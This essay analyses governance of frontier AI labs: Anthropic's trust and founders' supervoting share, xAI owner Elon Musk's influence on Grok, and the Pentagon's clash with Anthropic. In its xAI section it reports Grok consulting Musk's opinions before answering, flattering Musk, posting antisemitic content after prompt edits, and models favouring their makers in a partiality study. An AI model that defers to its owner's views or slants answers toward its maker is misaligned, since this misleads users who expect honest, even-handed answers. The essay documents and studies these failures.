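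The trust was also short of trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined the three remaining trustees on 21 October, filling one of two open seats. The last of the five seats was still empty when the company filed its prospectus five days later. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five trustees. The other two who were serving when Stubbs joined, Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, are experts on national security and economics.

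The phrase "financially disinterested" may slightly overstate the trustees' independence. They own no Anthropic shares, but Cuéllar went straight from the trust into a senior job at the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his conduct as a trustee, but a rule making trustees wait a few years before taking such jobs would remove that concern.

### What Anthropic kept private

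For three years after announcing the trust, Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs it. The company had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large. Morley and colleagues call this provision a "failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, therefore concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

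Some readers also credited the trust with more power than its published terms supported. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions, but the 2023 descriptions say only that it must receive advance notice of some of them. According to loops, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares. If Anthropic decided to give a government the weights of a model to rule with, the trustees would probably be told beforehand, but they could stop it only through the directors they elect.

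The agreement became public with the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the prospectus's 33 exhibits. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets that affect some of its funding from Google, so outsiders can now read the rules for trustees but not all of the terms that may push the company to grow.

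### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a new class of stock, Class F, created for the founders by the listing. Its single share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't pick. It gives the founders no right to profits, and selling more stock to the public cannot dilute it.

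Without the dual-class share structure, the founders would have a small minority of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of them owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares makes up about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After that, they would together own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

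A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so no founder can use it alone. A majority is four while all seven remain, but only two if three are left. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, treats four as alarmingly few and points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no part in the vote. If there is no majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. It disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

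According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which have given him irrevocable proxies. These votes matter little while the founders agree, because no number of ordinary shares can beat 50.1%. The charities' votes could matter more if the founders were deadlocked.

### Who can remove whom

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to decide the other three. Before the listing, those three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who was chosen by preferred investors. Ordinary shareholders can vote for those three seats but can't change the result unless the founders disagree among themselves.

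Employees other than the co-founders also get a class of voting stock, for limited purposes. They lose it if they join a competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also questioned who could amend Claude's constitution.

| Person or body | Who chooses them | Who can remove them |
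| --- | --- | --- |
| Four directors | The trust | The trust |
| Three directors | The founders, in practice | The founders, by electing someone else |
| Chief executive | The board | Any four directors, including the trust's four acting alone |
| Trustees | The serving trustees, after consulting the chief executive and directors | The other trustees, by not re-electing them |
| The trust's powers | Set in its agreement and the company's charter | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the terms |

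Formally, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive over the objection of all seven founders. That is a real check, stronger than any on a founder who controls his own board. But Amodei could keep his seat as a director, and the founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust.

OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees may be able to use a vote. Whether that makes the structure better depends on why employees would side with the founders. Employees know the company from the inside and could stop trustees from making a bad mistake, but they also own shares that would probably fall if the trust dismissed the chief executive.

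### Who decides on a dangerous release

The prospectus doesn't make clear whether management must defer to the board on releasing a model that looks dangerous. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule requiring this. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

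The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, was clearer about who decided. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and they had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. McCandlish was the first officer, and Kaplan replaced him that month. Both are among the seven co-founders, so the chief executive and the officer who made the initial decision under those rules now share control of the founders' vote.

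Directors who objected could overrule management or dismiss the chief executive. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, and the trust appointed both to the board. But trustees who thought the board was too relaxed would have to persuade four directors or replace them, possibly within days. OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt directly, which Anthropic's trustees can't do. Anthropic's advantage is that its trustees aren't also company directors, as most of the OpenAI foundation's directors are.

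KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that because the trust controls most of the board, the stock exchange exempts Anthropic from the requirement to have a fully independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

The more generous reading is that the founders limited their own power first and then protected those limits from investors. They designed the trust when Anthropic was small, and by 2026 they had let it elect most of the board. They could have kept control of a very valuable company by not creating the trust, as other technology founders have done. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares the plan to the extra votes that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, but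 Zuckerberg doesn't share his votes with six equals or let outsiders elect most of his board.

The Class F share also fixes the problem that the 2024 forum post identified, which was that a supermajority of ordinary investors might one day rewrite the trust to get faster profits. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general votes, so investors probably could not assemble a supermajority without them. This makes the trust safer from shareholders, but its survival depends more on the founders, whom it is also supposed to check.

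On a less generous reading, Anthropic gave its founders more power than they needed to keep investors from overriding the trust. It could have given the 50.1% vote to the trust itself, or let the founders use the vote against takeovers and changes to the trust but not to elect themselves as directors. Instead, it gave them the vote for nearly everything. The reason given in the filing is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which probably any founder would believe about himself.

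A decent reply is that handing everything to the trust would have been reckless. Five part-time trustees who elect one another, and who had two empty seats in October, are a weak basis for controlling a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and dividing power between them and the founders reduces that gamble. Even so, the founders could have accepted an expiry date for their vote, such as ten years after the listing. Without one, their vote, which exists because of their special qualities, could last as long as three of them want to stay.

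Money explains little of this. At the expected valuation, each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the promised donations, but the Class F share adds no money, only control. That makes it better evidence of a wish to decide than a large salary would be, though people who sincerely thought investors would ruin the company's safety work would want it too. The arrangement fits founders who distrust investors much more than they distrust themselves, which could come from overconfidence as easily as from ambition for control. Musk's terms in 2017 were more clearly about control, because they gave one man an initial majority of the board, while Amodei needs three other founders to carry a vote and can lose his job to directors he didn't choose.

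### Coxon's resignation and the call for a slowdown

Some of Anthropic's staff doubt that good governance on paper has made the company careful. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Five days later, paddo (2026) reported in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's thread had 169 million views.

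*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". This openness is unusual and has some value, given that former OpenAI employees once risked their shares by criticising the company. Anthropic's leaders accept most of what Coxon said about the danger, so ignorance can't explain the company's course. They disagree with him about whether a responsible company would keep going.

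Amodei proposes that everyone slow down together, though he opposes a general pause. His call in September won support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he set out what a law for frontier labs should contain. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A lab that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one.

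Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses it for its own benefit. The charge has some merit. Testing and risk assessments take up a larger share of a small lab's budget than of Anthropic's, whose revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. A delay that applies equally to all labs also tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the labs that are ahead.

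But the plan would put the most pressure on the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The waiting period would interrupt that process. A government that could block training could also stop Anthropic over the objections of its founders, trustees and shareholders. By the definition used here, that power is an institutional check, and Amodei and his co-founders couldn't remove it with their 50.1% share.

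Amodei's motives are harder to infer from the proposal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI in the months before it, and a company that is falling behind has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. A cynic can therefore attribute the plan to self-interest whether Anthropic is winning or losing, so the plan is poor evidence of self-interest. Amodei would reveal more about his motives if he kept supporting the law after amendments that hurt Anthropic in particular, such as an exemption for smaller labs or a regulator that the industry disliked.

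Slowing down alone would be a much clearer signal, but Anthropic isn't offering to do that. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will adopt the other measures only if its rivals do. Its contracts help explain why. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long pause could cost Anthropic money it needs for computing, even though the founders have made sure that no outside shareholder could vote to end the pause.

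## xAI, where one owner's views reached the model's answers

Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, can make decisions there without anyone else's agreement, whereas four of Anthropic's seven founders must agree before they can use their controlling vote. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users in public on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. Musk also posts his political opinions on X, so outsiders can compare them with Grok's answers. This makes xAI the best test among the frontier labs of whether a selector's preferences reach the AI.

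A developer can change a chatbot's answers by retraining the model, changing what it looks up, or editing its system prompt, the written instructions attached to every conversation. In 2025 xAI usually edited the prompt, which is quick and cheap.

Musk says he wants a "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral chatbot, and he complains, with some basis, that AI models lean left. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant on a political questionnaire. In another study, however, most models voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

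### The edit of 14 May 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered an instruction that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who it said hadn't absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

Three months later Grok began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast got one of these answers when it asked for a player's statistics. The problem lasted a few hours. xAI said that someone had edited the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock,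 but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", SpaceDaily reports. The edit matched his views, but there is no public evidence that he made or ordered it. One user received a reply from Grok stating that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This is consistent with xAI's account of an edited prompt but doesn't show who made the edit. If xAI's explanation is true, the person who changed the prompt had no authority to do so, and the episode is stronger evidence of weak internal controls than of an owner imposing his opinions.

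### July 2025

Musk's part in the July changes is much clearer. In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had answered that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier. Several studies support that answer. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

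Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler as an effective leader, and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and gave a different cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update had also led Grok to draw on users' posts even when they were extremist.

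These explanations are compatible, since the old instructions and the new one pushed in the same direction. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July. The company had little reason to do so if it thought the line harmless. But on 11 July the programmer Simon Willison found the same line in the prompt of the next model, Grok 4.

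Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. So the owner was working on the instructions himself, but they didn't produce the model he wanted.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Grok 4 came out late on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements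 and answered "Palestine". The Decoder reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt for Grok to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison and added an instruction to the prompt that Grok should not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

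If that explanation is right, nobody at xAI decided that Musk's opinions should count. His opinions reached the answers because the model had information about who owned it and could search for what he thought. An AI ruler could therefore defer to the views of the person who selected it even if that person had no wish to impose them. Outsiders noticed the deference to Musk within two days because xAI let users read the model's reasoning.

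### The November flattery

In November 2025 Grok posted answers on X that rated Musk fitter than LeBron James and more intelligent than Albert Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts within days, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok into "absurdly positive" statements about him, but The Daily Beast found that many of the questions had been open-ended. Neither account identifies a change to the prompt, the training or the searches, so the cause is unknown, though a deliberate attempt to promote Musk would probably have produced more believable praise.

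### Replaying the old prompts

The New York Times made the best measurement of the 2025 changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They used the developer interface and attached xAI's system prompts from different dates to recreate older versions of the chatbot.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the article, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

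xAI also sold businesses a separate version of Grok that ran without these instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, so the prompts are the most likely cause of the slant. Musk's most visible changes were therefore to a product for X's users. A government would be more likely to buy something like the business version, which the July prompts didn't affect.

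Musk sometimes intervened over a single answer. Here & Now (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

### Measurements from 2026

xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts, but changes made in training are much harder for outsiders to see. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in which scripted users revealed a political identity in small talk, asked about an issue and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Saved conversations from February 2026 that used the same script also let Timoneda compare the older Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, tested in July.

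AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (strongly against it) to 10 (strongly for legal access). Grok 3 had agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers to liberals averaged 4.7 at first and 3.9 by the last question, while its answers to strong conservatives still averaged 0.83. Most conversations ended without a clear position, though, and counting those as a neutral 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, which don't reveal the change. Timoneda writes that the change matches Musk's public statements but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

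Slant alone is poor evidence of an owner's intentions, as a test before the 2026 midterm elections showed. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

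GPT's choices were slightly more one-sided than Grok's, though nobody has reported OpenAI's chief executive demanding answers that favour Democrats. Much of Grok's lean seems to have come from its web searches. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found extra instructions that the user could not see in some of Grok's requests.

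Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, allows a more direct test of whether Musk's allies benefit. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones. But the politicians' ideology explained this difference. The further right someone had voted in Congress, the more conservative their biography read on both sites, and the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies read as more liberal on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

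Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money. The gap is well within the margin of error. Koch and Posztos can't rule out a small favour, and their classifier can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions. Still, one would expect a larger gap if the encyclopedia existed to help Musk's candidates.

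Favouring the company itself is closer to the self-interest the fourth premise predicts. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a preregistered experiment, tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories about the companies that make them. It estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed its bad news than other companies' bad news, after allowing for how positive those models were in general and how damaging each story was. A score of 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean total praise for the company's own conduct and total condemnation of everyone else's.

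| Company | Partiality towards itself |
| --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The last three scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering. When asked how a user should treat xAI in light of that story, Grok 4.3 replied, "No changes needed", and cited the company's quick response in its favour. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example. They don't know why the other four companies' models are partial to their makers. The companies may have intended it, it may be a side effect of training on company documents, or the models may have developed it on their own. At all four companies the newest model was the least partial, but newer models may also be better at recognizing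 a test.

### Who can overrule Musk

xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in May 2024, according to state records reported in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI over its own move towards profit at the time. The change probably made little practical difference, because he controlled xAI either way.

On 2 February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public that June. Musk held about 82% of the votes after the listing. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, holders of this class elect just over half the board. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of the class. When other holders sell, their shares usually convert to ordinary shares with one vote each, so his share of the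 remaining Class B votes grows. In 2017, by contrast, he told OpenAI's founders that his control would shrink.

Shareholders who object can't easily go to court either. To sue directors on the company's behalf, they must together own 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. They have also waived jury trials and class actions in disputes over how the company is run.

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, also through shares with ten votes each, and can replace directors who oppose him. But in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials responsible for large public pension funds, called the reported plan for SpaceX "even more restrictive" than Meta's arrangement, citing the rule that only Class B holders can remove Musk. Meta's models showed no partiality towards the company in Finke and Casper's test. One man's voting control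 therefore doesn't by itself produce an AI that protects his business, and it may matter less than how closely he supervises the AI's answers.

Outside pressure has had some effect on xAI. Regulators in several countries have investigated sexual images made with Grok, and Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned investors it could lose access to some markets, as had already happened. But Timoneda notes that developers face no external check on their models' political content.

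### From a chatbot to an AI ruler

Musk promised to fix particular answers, and Grok then changed in the direction he wanted. This is good evidence that a selector's preferences can pass into an AI. It is weaker evidence of ambition for control, because someone who sincerely believed that Grok had absorbed a left-wing bias would also have tried to correct it. The answer about political violence counts somewhat against that explanation, since Musk objected to a claim that research supported. He could make the explanation more convincing by letting people he doesn't employ decide what counts as neutral.

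Musk is also unusual among owners because he complains about individual answers in public, which makes his influence easy to trace. Other lab leaders might interfere less, or they might do it more quietly. The small partiality scores for Anthropic and OpenAI don't show which is true, because nobody outside those companies knows what caused them.

A chatbot's political slant is a poor guide to how its maker would design a system to govern. Whether an AI's answers favor low taxes or are carefully balanced, it could give every citizen equal weight in Hibbard's formula or serve only its owner.

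The Grok episodes came to light because huge numbers of people could question Grok in public and compare its answers. If an AI decided benefit claims or awarded contracts, each person would see only their own decision, and only someone with thousands of cases could detect a modest bias. Even with Grok, Timoneda could compare the two releases only because the February conversations had been saved, since xAI no longer lets anyone query Grok 3. An auditor of an AI ruler would need access to its old versions and couldn't rely on the owner to keep them.

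## United States officials and their power over AI companies

Musk can change Grok's answers, but only a government could make them binding on citizens. The officials who direct federal AI policy in the United States would therefore also be among the people choosing an AI ruler. Voters elect only two of these officials, the president and vice president. In 2026 this group gained some influence over which models AI companies could release, and it tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

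### Who directs AI policy

The president nominates the heads of departments and their senior deputies, and the Senate must confirm them. The most important for AI include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Confirmation lets senators question nominees in public and examine their finances, but a president whose party controls the Senate can usually get his nominees confirmed. The Senate confirmed Hegseth 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

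White House advisers don't need Senate confirmation, although some have more influence than a department head. Susie Wiles, who had managed Trump's 2024 campaign, led AI policy for eight months while she was his chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. She and others then departed, which left a gap.

Several of these officials came from the technology industry. Michael was an executive at Uber, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, worked at the data company Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, helped shape the administration's AI action plan. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reports that Krishnan was leaving at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification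 of Trump's AI agenda*, describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as unlikely but lasting. When another AI adviser arrived that September, Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw little reason to expect a change on safety.

People get these posts mainly because the president chooses them, and the dice experiments with students didn't test that kind of selection. Someone who serves at the president's pleasure has to keep his confidence, which probably favours loyalty and agreement more than ambition for control. A person who badly wants to make the decisions may find it hard to work for somebody who can overrule them every day. The president himself had to win a national election, which is a much harsher form of selection.

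### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks is the best-known investor who went to work on AI policy. He founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017, and in December 2024 Trump chose him as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked as a "special government employee", a status for people who serve up to 130 days a year and can keep their outside jobs.

A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. The official who appoints them can waive the rule after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, and wrote in them that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings.

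In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's finances. The newspaper counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. His disclosures listed most of those companies as software or hardware businesses, and didn't include the value of his remaining investments or the dates when he sold the others. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that the conflict-of-interest claim was false, that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

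There is no public finding that Sacks broke the law. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, says he steered policy to benefit the industry, but it is hard to infer his motives from that. An investor who sincerely believes that regulation holds back AI will buy shares in AI companies and then oppose regulation in office. He would favor the same policies whether he was acting on his beliefs or protecting his investments. A decision that Sacks supported even though it clearly hurt Craft's companies would be more informative, as would a full list of what he sold and when.

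The accusation against Sacks also concerns money more than control, so his case is more useful as evidence about the rules that filter who becomes an adviser. Requiring every adviser to sell all their investments before starting would keep out many people with large AI holdings, and the waivers let some of them in. The waivers also let in people who understand the industry, which is the usual argument for granting them. But the White House decides whether its own adviser's interests are too large.

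Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026, but he still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council, whose members include Google's Sergey Brin and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, can only advise. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) still called Sacks a Trump AI adviser in November and reported that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI political group, are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm. The third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relationships.

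### Two limits Anthropic wouldn't drop

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic had security clearance for top-secret work and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

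The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Michael that existing law hadn't been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

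Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

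Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

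After the announcement, Michael finished a four-page memo on Monday 2 March and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote it instead. He wrote that Anthropic had become more of a risk by insisting on its terms and by behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On Wednesday he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

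Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The government later said its real concern was that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Any AI lab could do this in principle, since nobody can fully inspect a large model, but the department tests each new version before using it.

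The government had a better argument about exceptions. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time if it needed to go beyond one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to call a company during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, makes the wider argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

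### OpenAI takes the work

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement reflected the same two principles, no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Altman admitted OpenAI's announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company amended the deal.

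On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, some employees of OpenAI and Google asked the court to let them support Anthropic in a personal capacity. The 38 people who signed their brief argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage specialists from discussing the dangers of AI. Retired military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support of Anthropic in one or both of its cases.

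Government contracts can filter out cautious labs, just as the race does. A government that wants an AI without certain limits doesn't have to persuade a lab that objects if another lab will supply one. If the government were choosing an AI ruler, the remaining labs could be the ones that had asked for the fewest limits. A lab head therefore has less power to refuse than the second premise suggests, unless the lab is far ahead of the rest or the others refuse too.

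Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts or fears about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and other military-related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

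Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had punished it without giving it a fair chance to respond. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company. The first law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that open disagreement over a contract was not sabotage or subversion. She also found that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, as the law requires. Government lawyers conceded that he had no legal power to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, but they wouldn't agree to an injunction against that ban.

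Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to use a different supplier.

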